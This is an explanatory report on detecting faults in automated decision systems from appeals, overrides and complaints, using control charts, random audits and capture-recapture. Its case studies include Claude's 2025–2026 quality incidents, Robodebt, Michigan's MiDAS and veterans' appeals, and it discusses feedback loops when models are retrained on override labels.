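limits = average rate ± 3 × √(average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ decisions that week)

Suppose an insurer usually denies about 2,000 claims a week, and patients appeal 4% of the denials within 30 days. The chart for the next three weeks might look like this:

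| Week | Denials | Appeals within 30 days | Appeal rate | Upper limit | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2,000 | 84 | 4.2% | 5.3% | No |
| 22 | 3,000 | 126 | 4.2% | 5.1% | No |
| 23 | 1,200 | 72 | 6.0% | 5.7% | Yes |

Week 22 had the most appeals, but only because the insurer denied more claims. Week 23 had the fewest appeals and is the only week that needs investigating. An insurer that charted the number of appeals would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both weeks.

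If nothing changes, a week falls outside the limits by chance about once every 370 weeks, or seven years. The eight-week rule adds some false alarms but catches smaller changes. In the example with 118 complaints a week, the count can vary by chance from about 86 to 150, so one week with 136 wouldn't signal a change. But if errors had doubled, most weeks would be above 118, and eight such weeks in a row would probably occur within a few months.

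The formula assumes that people complain independently, which they don't in organised campaigns. It also gives very narrow limits for large systems. With two million decisions a week and a 4% appeal rate, the limits are only 0.04 percentage points either side of the average, and a public holiday could easily push the rate outside them. A large organisation should base its limits on how much the weekly rate has varied.

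### Denominators and subgroups

Override rates are usually calculated per alert shown, which can hide a fault that makes the software miss orders it should flag. Suppose a hospital's software normally shows 500 alerts on 10,000 drug orders and doctors override 350 of them. After an update, the software misses half the orders it should flag, so it shows 250 alerts on the next 10,000 orders and doctors override 175. The override rate is still 70%, but a second chart, of alerts per order, would show a drop from 5% to 2.5%.

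A fault that affects few people can also go unnoticed in the overall appeal rate. Suppose 200 of the insurer's 2,000 weekly denials are for physiotherapy, and a fault triples their appeal rate from 4% to 12%. Total appeals rise from 80 to 96, or 4.8% of denials, which is within the limits. On a separate chart for physiotherapy, the upper limit is about 8.2%, so the 12% rate exceeds it in the first week.

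Charting more subgroups produces more false alarms. With 50 subgroups, the insurer would investigate around seven a year. It therefore makes sense to group cases by factors that faults are likely to depend on, such as software version, type of claim or hospital site.

### Other reasons for a jump or fall

A point outside the limits shows that something changed, but the model may be the same as before.

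| Other cause | What it can do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New interface | Makes objecting easier or harder | Introduce the new screen to some users first and compare them with the rest |
| New staff or habits | Changes override rates, because some people override far more than others and alert fatigue can build up | Chart only the staff who worked in both periods |
| Publicity | Prompts people to report problems they had ignored | See whether complaints also rose about decisions made long before the jump |
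| Changed appeal rule | Lets more or fewer people appeal | Count only the appeals that both the old and new rules would allow |
| Different cases | Brings in more cases that people tend to contest | Compare cases of the same type |
| Appeals still to come | Makes recent weeks look too good | Compare decisions at the same age |

The last cause affects every chart of appeals. Suppose 30% of the insurer's appeals arrive within a week of the denial. A week after a normal batch of 2,000 denials, the insurer has received 24 appeals, a rate of 1.2%, which looks like a big improvement on the usual 4%. If a fault had doubled the appeal rate, the insurer would have received 48, or 2.4%, which still looks better than 4%. The insurer should compare only the appeals received in the first seven days after each batch. The average is then 1.2% and the upper limit about 1.9%, so the doubled rate would exceed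 the limit after one week.

Several causes can coincide, since a new model is often released with a new interface. The most direct check is to run old cases through the current system and see whether the outputs have changed. This won't reveal a fault in new data, such as weights that a hospital has started recording in pounds instead of kilograms, so somebody should also audit a small random sample of decisions from before and after the jump.

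### Faults in hospital alerts

Hospital alert software often breaks without anyone noticing at first. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an article on the law on harm from faulty decision support, cites the 2016 conclusion by Wright and others that malfunctions were widespread and that testing, monitoring and feedback systems were inadequate to catch them before they reached users.

A fault can produce false alerts or stop valid ones from appearing. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults, including both kinds, at various healthcare organisations. All nine concerned how a patient takes a drug, for example by mouth or on the skin. A common cause was that the lists behind the alerts included routes by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body, so an eye drop could trigger a warning meant for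 tablets.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes pop-up alerts with design faults. One alert was supposed to remind doctors to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital, but it also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Its override rate depended on how many patients there were and how ill they were, so a busy month could look like a new fault. Another alert about home medicines appeared if doctors started the check before pharmacists had finished their part. Doctors would have had good reason to dismiss both alerts, but no one could have told what was wrong from a count of dismissals.

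Clinicians' comments could explain a jump in overrides, because a doctor who types "this patient isn't being admitted" has practically identified the fault. But clinicians may write too few useful comments for a hospital to rely on them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians typed a comment for 13,461 of them, less than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Most of the others cited a doctor's instructions, a protocol or the patient's circumstances. For another 38% of overrides, clinicians gave no reason. As soon as its chart shows a jump in overrides of an alert, a hospital might learn more by asking a few of the clinicians who dismissed it.

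### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that one fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, and two days later it was 16%.

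A chart of all complaints would probably have missed the fault for the first three weeks. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall complaint rate would rise to only 1.03%, and at the peak it would reach 1.64%. A chart for the misconfigured servers alone would have shown 5% from the beginning. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while most got none.

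Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still pass a test. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults hard to reproduce. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed contradictory. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with recent changes to its systems, and it didn't immediately suspect the traffic change. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed reports from users with helping it find the bugs.

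Much the same happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

| Change | Started | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept deleting it | 26 March | 10 April | The tool became forgetful and repetitive |
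| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Scores fell 3% on one coding evaluation |

Anthropic had trouble telling the first reports from normal variation in feedback. A control chart is meant to help with this, but one chart of all feedback might not have been enough, because each change affected different users at different times. The deletion bug also appears to have caused complaints that people were using up their allowance too quickly. Sorting complaints by topic would have separated these from the complaints about forgetfulness.

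Seven months earlier, Anthropic had said it was developing more sensitive evaluations, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the new problems. Two unrelated experiments inside the company helped hide the deletion bug, which took more than a week to diagnose. The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when the company ran broader evaluations.

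Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Users who leave stop complaining, so complaints can fall while a fault continues. Anthropic thanked the people who had used its feedback command or posted examples it could reproduce.

These accounts show that users can notice faults that a developer's tests miss. They don't show how often a jump in complaints indicates a fault, because companies have little reason to publish detailed accounts of false alarms.

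### Robodebt

A control chart can't detect a fault that has been there from the start, because the fault is already included in the chart's average. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and used simple averaging rather than machine learning, had such a fault. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the welfare department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

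Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits. The system averages the annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight. The person then appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and has to disprove this or repay money. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had stable incomes.

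People who appealed to an independent tribunal often exposed the fault. A royal commission found that in 431 cases, going back to 2016, the tribunal wasn't satisfied that debts calculated by averaging were accurate, the Canberra Times reports. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114. Other counts of the adverse rulings are lower. A minister told Parliament there were 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and the University of Sydney (2023) gives 220.

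By the commission's count, averaging failed in 79% of these cases. For comparison, an article in the AI Incident Database reports that the tribunal changed 22% of all decisions by the benefits agency in 2015–16. The two percentages are defined differently, but the gap is large enough that a separate chart for debts based on averaging would probably have stood out. The number of cases would not have stood out, because there was only about one case for every 1,460 debts.

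The reasons for the rulings mattered more than how many there were. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that using averaging to raise debts was unlawful. That reasoning applied to everyone whose debt was based on averaging, whether or not they had appealed. Carney made four more such rulings that year.

Few people outside the department could see the pattern. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* explains that the tribunal's first tier held hearings in private and didn't publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, but the department never appealed. According to the University of Sydney, the government also didn't tell all the tribunal's members about the earlier rulings, so they couldn't easily learn from one another's cases.

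Some officials in the department were counting successful appeals. An exhibit list from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists an email whose subject line mentions a third successful appeal and adds "now there's a fourth!" Yet the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted never having read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department could accept a ruling's result for one person, reject its reasoning and keep averaging everyone else's income.

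Public criticism led to a pause in January 2017, but the scheme resumed after the Ombudsman concluded that April that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. In 2018, an article by Carney and another tribunal ruling prompted officials to seek outside legal advice. The draft advice was that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. In September 2019, two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after receiving that advice.

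Carney argues that Australian law has become good at resolving individual disputes about benefits but still deals poorly with harm caused by a whole system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the new tribunal publish them. It also wanted managers to review and respond to feedback from frontline staff. An agency could still ignore the rulings if all this were done, but senior officials would find it harder to say they hadn't known, and outsiders could see the pattern.

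### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to help identify fraud. Steve Gray, who directed a project that helped unemployed people, noticed a big increase in fraud cases around that time (Michigan Public (2015)). A chart of fraud findings would have shown this kind of change if the agency had used the years before MiDAS as its baseline. In one case Gray commented on, a man had spent $2,000 on a lawyer, and the judge found no evidence of fraud.

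Judges who heard the appeals were among the first to warn of problems, according to *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*, an article based on records obtained by the Detroit Free Press. The agency's managers repeatedly complained about the judges to a senior official, who pressured those who criticised MiDAS. One judge complained of being banned from hearing fraud cases.

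Many people never reached a judge. State auditors found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports this along with a "92% error rate", which seems to be an overturn rate, since only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. It was still high enough to justify checking the other cases.

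Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed its fraud findings. An initial review of 22,427 cases found no fraud in 93% of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) then gave results for all 62,784 fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the findings the computer had made alone and 44% of those it had referred to an investigator. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, while appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases.

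A reversal didn't always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said in most of these cases people had received too much but hadn't intended fraud. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. This was much the same mistake as in Robodebt. Government Technology reported that officials refused to explain why MiDAS had made so many false accusations. The agency kept using it, but required a human to verify each finding of fraud.

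## Estimating the true error rate from appeals and random audits

Michigan's unemployment agency discovered how unreliable its fraud decisions were by reviewing all 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Few organisations can afford to do that. It is cheaper to combine the results of appeals, which give a minimum number of errors, with a random audit, which estimates how many errors nobody contested.

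### What reversals prove on their own

If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals because they were mistakes, the true number of wrong removals is at least 47,000. It is higher if nobody contested some of the errors.

Agarwal and colleagues, the Meta employees who warned about accuracy scores based on appeals, build a test on this reasoning, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't apply the test to a real platform. The number of reversals is a valid lower bound on the number of errors even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, although it may be far too low to be useful.

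The test compares this bound with a target that the platform set in advance. Suppose the platform had promised that no more than 3% of its removals would be wrong. It has reversed 4.7%, so it seems to have missed the target. But some reversals may not be admissions of error. The platform may have restored a post out of goodwill, because the author sent new evidence or because its rules had changed. Allowing for these cases gives

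minimum error rate = (1 − share of reversals that weren't real errors) × reversals ÷ removals

The target allows 30,000 errors, so the platform missed it unless more than 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals (36.2%) weren't real errors. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even figure so that readers can judge whether it is plausible. A platform could also measure the share of reversals that weren't real errors by having staff decide a sample of successful appeals again without knowing the result.

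The platform doesn't have to wait for every appeal to arrive. The number of reversals can only rise, so it would pass 30,000 when about 64% of the 47,000 had come in. If the platform were heading for 150,000 reversals, it would pass 30,000 after 20% had come in. Checking every day would add false alarms with a control chart, but it doesn't here because the test involves no random sampling.

### When the bound fails

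The bound is valid only if each reversal comes from the removals in the denominator and is counted once. Suppose a platform removes 2 million posts in June and 500,000 in July, and 2% of each month's removals are wrong. If its only reversals in July are of June's 40,000 errors, dividing them by July's removals gives an error rate of 8%, four times the true rate.

Records can also mix successful appeals with posts that the platform restored in bulk after a software fault. Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation when the test shows a missed target, so analysts should rule them out before attributing the miss to the model.

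The appeal reviewer must also have the same evidence as the original decision-maker and apply the same rules just as strictly. If reviewers restore posts whenever they are in doubt, they will reverse some removals that an auditor would call correct. Insurers would have to discount their reversals more than most platforms would, because patients and doctors often send new documents with an appeal.

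Reviewers make the lower bound too high when they reverse correct removals. If they uphold wrongful removals, the bound is looser but still valid.

### The same test for missed violations

Users' reports give a similar bound on the violations that a platform missed. If a user reports a post that the platform had left up, and the platform agrees that it broke the rules all along, the post counts as a confirmed miss. Recall, the share of violations that the platform caught, then has a ceiling:

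highest possible recall = correct removals ÷ (correct removals + confirmed misses)

With a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall can't be higher than 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. If 47,000 of the removals were wrong, the ceiling falls to 87.2%. A platform that had promised to catch 95% of violations would have failed either way. Confirmed misses equal to about 5.3% of removals are enough to show that a platform fell short of that target, no matter how many other misses go unreported.

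This calculation must include every removal of violating posts, whether by software, by moderators or through account closures. If another team at the platform had correctly removed 2 million more violations, the ceiling would be 95.5%, and the platform might have kept its promise. A drop in the number of violations can also lower the ceiling, because removals fall too. This happens if confirmed misses from rarer or harder cases stay level.

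### Why passing the test doesn't show good quality

A platform may have few reversals only because its users seldom appeal or because it rejects appeals it should grant. If a platform lets authors appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed a target of 3% of removals, so it will meet the target even if every removal was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" instead of treating it as a pass, and to set the threshold for doing so before anyone sees the data. They acknowledge that the test gives less protection to groups that appeal less, because errors affecting those groups are less likely to push the count over the target.

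A platform could avoid missing its accuracy target by choosing a very lenient one. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy they achieved but not to set a target beforehand. Outsiders therefore usually have data on reversals but no target to compare it with.

### Turning the bound into an estimate

To estimate the total number of errors, an organisation needs to audit a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 10% of them, and the insurer reverses 80% of those. Experts then review 400 randomly chosen denials from the other 90,000 and find that 24, or 6%, were wrong.

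| Denials | Number | Estimated errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 8,000 | 8,000 | Appeal records |
| Appealed and upheld | 2,000 | 0 | Appeal records |
| Not appealed | 90,000 | 5,400 | Audit |
| All | 100,000 | 13,400 | Both |

Appeals alone would place the error rate anywhere from 8% to 98%. With the audit, the estimate is 13.4%. Its margin of error depends on the size of the unappealed group and of the sample:

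margin = 1.96 × share not appealed × √(share wrong in audit × (1 − share wrong in audit) ÷ files reviewed)

The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.9 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 11.3% to 15.5%. The overturn rate of 80% is about six times the estimate, similar to the gap in the 2019 Medicare figures.

Using the appeal records also saves work. If the experts had ignored them and reviewed 400 denials drawn from all 100,000, the margin of error would have been about 3.3 points. They would have needed to read about 1,000 files to reduce it to 2.1 points.

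The formula for the margin is unreliable when errors are rare. If the experts found no errors among the 400 files, it would give a margin of zero. But if 0.75% of the unappealed denials were wrong, a sample of 400 would still contain no errors about one time in 20, so the insurer could have 675 undiscovered errors.

If the insurer draws the sample before the deadline for appeals, some errors it recorded as unappealed may later be reversed on appeal, and it could count them twice. It can avoid this by waiting for the deadline, or by drawing the sample earlier and sorting the files into appealed and unappealed once the deadline has passed.

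### Auditing the appealed cases too

The table counts every reversed denial as an error and every upheld denial as correct, but an audit can check these appeal decisions too. Suppose experts find that 10% of the reversed denials had been correct on the original evidence and that 15% of the upheld ones were wrong. The appealed group then contains 7,200 + 300 = 7,500 errors instead of 8,000, and the total falls to 12,900, or 12.9%.

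Auditors can sample suspicious groups more heavily if they later weight each group by its true size. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) did this with an AI system that answers questions about heart disease. Experts reviewed 100 of the 14,274 claims from the system that an automatic verifier had accepted. Of the reviewed claims that a second automated judge had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the randomly chosen ones.

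The experts found five errors. Weighting lowered the estimate from 5% to 3.2%. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%, or 95 to 963 wrong claims. None of the five errors was an outright invention. For example, two answers gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170.

### Capture–recapture

Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching it twice. If they mark 100 fish, release them, and later find 20 marked fish in a second catch of 100, they infer that the first catch contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake. The lake would then hold about 500. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate errors when two separate channels detect them:

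estimated errors = errors found by audit × errors reversed on appeal ÷ errors found by both

Suppose an audit finds 600 errors and appeals lead to 2,500 reversals, with 150 errors in both groups. People successfully appealed a quarter of the errors that the auditors found. If they successfully appealed the same share of all errors, there were 10,000 errors in total. Unlike the insurer's calculation, this one doesn't require the auditors to recognise every error they see.

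It does require that errors found by one channel are no more likely than others to be found by the second. Audits and appeals usually violate this condition, because both auditors and affected people spot obvious mistakes more easily. In the next example, 10,000 removals are wrong, half of them obviously and half subtly. Auditors check a random tenth of all removals and recognise 90% of the obvious errors they see but only 30% of the subtle ones.

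| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Reversed on appeal | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Found by the audit | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Found by both | 180 | 15 | 195 |

The formula gives 600 × 2,500 ÷ 195, or about 7,700 errors, which is 23% too low. The overlap is too large because both channels mostly find the obvious errors. Calculating obvious and subtle errors separately would give the correct figure of 5,000 each. In practice, no database records how obvious an error is, but analysts could remove some of the bias by separating cases by language or type of post.

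The estimate can also be biased upward. If the platform restores wrongly removed posts as soon as auditors find them, their authors have no reason to appeal. If this reduces the overlap from 195 to 50 and the number of reversals from 2,500 to 2,355, the estimate rises to about 28,000.

Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. If the auditors had checked only 1% of removals, they would have found about 60 errors, of which about 20 would also have been reversed on appeal. By chance, the overlap could easily have been 12 or 27, giving an estimate of 12,500 or 5,600.

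For these reasons, Agarwal and colleagues consider capture–recapture practically useless for content moderation, but that may be too harsh. When auditors miss many errors and the overlap is large, it can be a rough check on whether the audit's estimate is too low. In the example with the larger audit, multiplying the auditors' 600 errors by ten would give 6,000, which is further from the true number than the capture–recapture estimate of 7,700.

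### When an audit and appeals disagree

Suppose the platform with 47,000 reversals also audits a random sample and concludes, with 97.5% confidence, that at most 2% of its million removals were wrong. If the reversals were all correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the reversals and the audit's 2% limit cannot both be right. This conflict does not show that the model has got worse.

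Agarwal and colleagues show that this conclusion doesn't follow. Genuine reversals can't outnumber errors, so they can exceed the audit's upper limit only when that limit is below the true number of errors. A sound audit produces a limit that low at most 2.5% of the time, however accurate the model is. If the model gets worse, a sound audit will find more errors and its limit will rise. Reversals above the limit are therefore a reason to suspect the audit or the records. The sample may be unrepresentative, the two sets of figures may cover different removals, or the auditors may be applying a more forgiving standard than the people who decide appeals.

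### Random reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The auditors of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals were much more forgiving than the court above it. The Board's human judges decide cases in which the government has refused veterans disability payments or other benefits. Veterans who disagree with the Board's decision can appeal to the independent Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which can reverse the decision or remand it (send it back to the Board for more work).

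The Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for review by a team of attorneys, who wrote to the judge suggesting a correction if they found a legal error. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection as an experiment covering nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally good before review, so if the reviews led judges to correct errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions and the court should have remanded fewer. The study found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands.

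Over the same period, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) article by two of the researchers, compares the attorneys' reviews with the court's rulings on the same decisions. The attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate. Because both groups reviewed the same decisions, the selection of cases for appeal can't explain the gap.

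When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of them, although veterans presumably appealed the ones they had the best chance of overturning.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because finding more errors would have lowered the accuracy score the Board wanted to report. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the reviews to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office and come to suspect that its work wasn't helping veterans, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*.

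Later rules were also lenient. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that reviewers looked only for errors they considered "undebatable". An error counted only if most of the team and its chief agreed. In fiscal year 2022, the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions under the newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. GAO also found that the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years studied and didn't monitor whether judges corrected the errors. Board officials said in 2024 that judges now had to tell reviewers in writing whether they were correcting errors.

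### What counts as an error at the Board

The Board disputes that the court's remands show serious mistakes. Its vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, told a congressional hearing in 2023 that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). Arnold added that 78% of appeals end in a remand that no judge of the court has considered, usually because the two sides' lawyers have agreed to it, much like a settlement. When the court's judges rule on the merits, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse only one or two dozen.

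About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remands are that the Board didn't explain its findings adequately. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery*, argue that most of the court's output is wasted effort because it sends cases back for better explanations. A badly explained denial may still be the right result. But GAO notes that when the two sides agree to a remand, they generally acknowledge a factual or legal error or a need for more information, so the Board can't dismiss all of these cases as technicalities.

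The lower bound depends heavily on how an analyst defines error. If veterans appeal at most 8% of decisions and the court remands about 80% of those, remands are at most about 6.4% of all decisions. Outright reversals alone are less than 0.03%. Both figures are below the 8% error rate that the Board's 92% accuracy goal allows, so the Board would have passed Agarwal and colleagues' test even though its reviewers missed most of the defects that the court found in the same decisions.

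A similar weakness in the insurer's audit would make its estimate far too low. If its experts recognised only one in six errors, the 6% they found would mean that 36% of unappealed denials were wrong. The error rate across all denials would then be about 40%, far above the interval of 11.3% to 15.5%, which accounts only for sampling error. Reviewing more files wouldn't correct the estimate, because the experts would still miss the same share of errors.

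The insurer could test its experts by mixing some denials that had been reversed on appeal into their files without telling them. If the experts judged most of these denials correct, the insurer would know that they and the appeal reviewers were using different standards or different evidence. To find mistakes that both groups shared, it would need outside reviewers who had learned the rules independently, like the veterans' court.

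## Overrides and appeal outcomes as retraining labels

Companies have improved models by training the next version on overturned denials and rejected recommendations, since each of these records seems to include its own correction. But the records also reflect who objected and why, and a new model will learn those patterns along with the corrections.

### From a contested decision to a training example

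Suppose an insurer wants a model that predicts which denials are wrong, so that staff can recheck them before sending them out. To build its training data from past appeals, it has to decide four things:

1. Which cases to include. It could use only the denials that patients appealed, which are few and unusual, or all denials, most of which nobody has checked.
2. What label to give a contested case. The obvious choice is "wrong" for a reversed denial and "correct" for an upheld one, although some reversals only reflect new documents.
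3. What to assume about uncontested cases. They could count as correct or as unknown.
4. How much weight to give each example. If reversals are rare, the insurer may count each one several times so that the model doesn't ignore them.

Retraining on overrides requires the same choices. The label is usually the professional's own answer, which can be worse than the model's. In Yi and colleagues' study of eardrum images, it was worse in most of the rejections.

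### Silence is not agreement

Counting uncontested cases as correct does the most damage. Suppose the insurer issues 5,000 denials to each of two groups, and 10% of the denials in each group are wrong. People in Group A appeal 40% of their wrongful denials, people in Group B appeal 10%, and 90% of these appeals succeed. Nobody wins an appeal against a correct denial.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
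| Wrongful denials | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongful denials appealed | 200 | 50 |
| Reversed, so labelled "wrong" | 180 | 45 |
| Error rate according to the labels | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |

Of the 1,000 wrongful denials, 775 enter the training data as examples of correct decisions. The model also learns to rate a denial in Group A as four times as likely to be wrong as one in Group B. If staff recheck the denials the model rates as most doubtful, they will mostly recheck Group A's, and Group B's errors will go undetected.

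Testing the model on old records wouldn't expose the problem, because their labels have the same gap. Training on more of these records would only reinforce it. Removing group membership from the model's inputs may not help either, since a postcode or an employer can reveal much the same information.

Some systems treat a lack of response as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a coding assistant that records a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a good suggestion, the assistant therefore records it as rejected.

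Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, similarly trained a model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a reply from Meta's chatbot. They labelled replies with a heart 1 and all others 0. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10% to help the model learn from these rare examples. This doesn't reveal which of the other replies users liked. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as people said goodbye. An accurate answer about tax could therefore get a low score just because people seldom give hearts to tax advice.

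### When the old model influences the labels

Automation bias can also corrupt the labels. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Staff correct 40 of the errors and accept the other 60, and the organisation uses the final decisions as labels. The old model matches those labels 96% of the time, but a perfect new model would match them only 94% of the time.

This reversal happens whenever staff catch fewer than half of the errors. Unnecessary overrides don't affect the comparison, because they lower both scores equally. Even attentive staff can catch fewer than half. The Allegheny County call workers overrode only 43% of the labels that the glitch had made mandatory.

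Retraining can repeat the problem with each new version, creating a feedback loop. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of this, used the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom had died. In the scenario it simulated, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and a doctor who trusts the model switches the patient to palliative care. The patient's death then appears in the record to confirm the prediction. The simulation changed the label from "survived" to "died" whenever the model made this mistake and the doctor trusted it.

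The labels can deteriorate quickly. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, and a model wrongly predicts death for 20% of the survivors, doctors who always trust it will add 180 false deaths to the new data. Nearly two-thirds of the recorded deaths would then come from the model's mistakes.

Adam and colleagues compared three versions of a model over two decades of records. The version retrained on clean labels did best. The version retrained on corrupted labels did worse than the third, which was trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated.

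The damage may not show up in the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random survivor. In a test with a simpler model, the false-positive rate kept rising while the AUC stayed level. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if the model begins to predict death for too many of them.

Retraining on only the latest year's data was among the worst approaches, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital records. The decline was slower when the model was retrained on all the data, and also when doctors trusted the model less. The researchers also tried leaving suspect cases out of retraining. Dropping every patient whom the model had predicted would die worked almost as well as knowing exactly which labels were false. Dropping only the least confident of these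 predictions worked worse than dropping cases at random.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), the same researchers found that the choice of threshold also matters. The threshold with the best initial balance of precision and recall wrongly flagged 19% of survivors, but a stricter one that wrongly flagged 9% gave better results in the long run. They also found that correcting a random half of the false labels could protect the model better than halving false alarms. This suggests that overrides and appeals can slow a feedback loop, although people don't choose which errors to contest at random.

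Both papers describe a worst case, in which a wrong prediction can make itself come true. Often, a correct alert instead looks like a false alarm in the record, because doctors acted on it and saved the patient. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that updating a risk score that already guides treatment can make its probabilities inaccurate.

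A later study of a deployed hospital model suggests the effect can be modest. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and those who agreed were more likely to act. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the effects added up over time.

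Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate from the training data, since the alert may have prevented the deterioration. This may reduce the bias, but it also removes every genuine false alarm, so the new model has fewer examples of when not to raise an alert.

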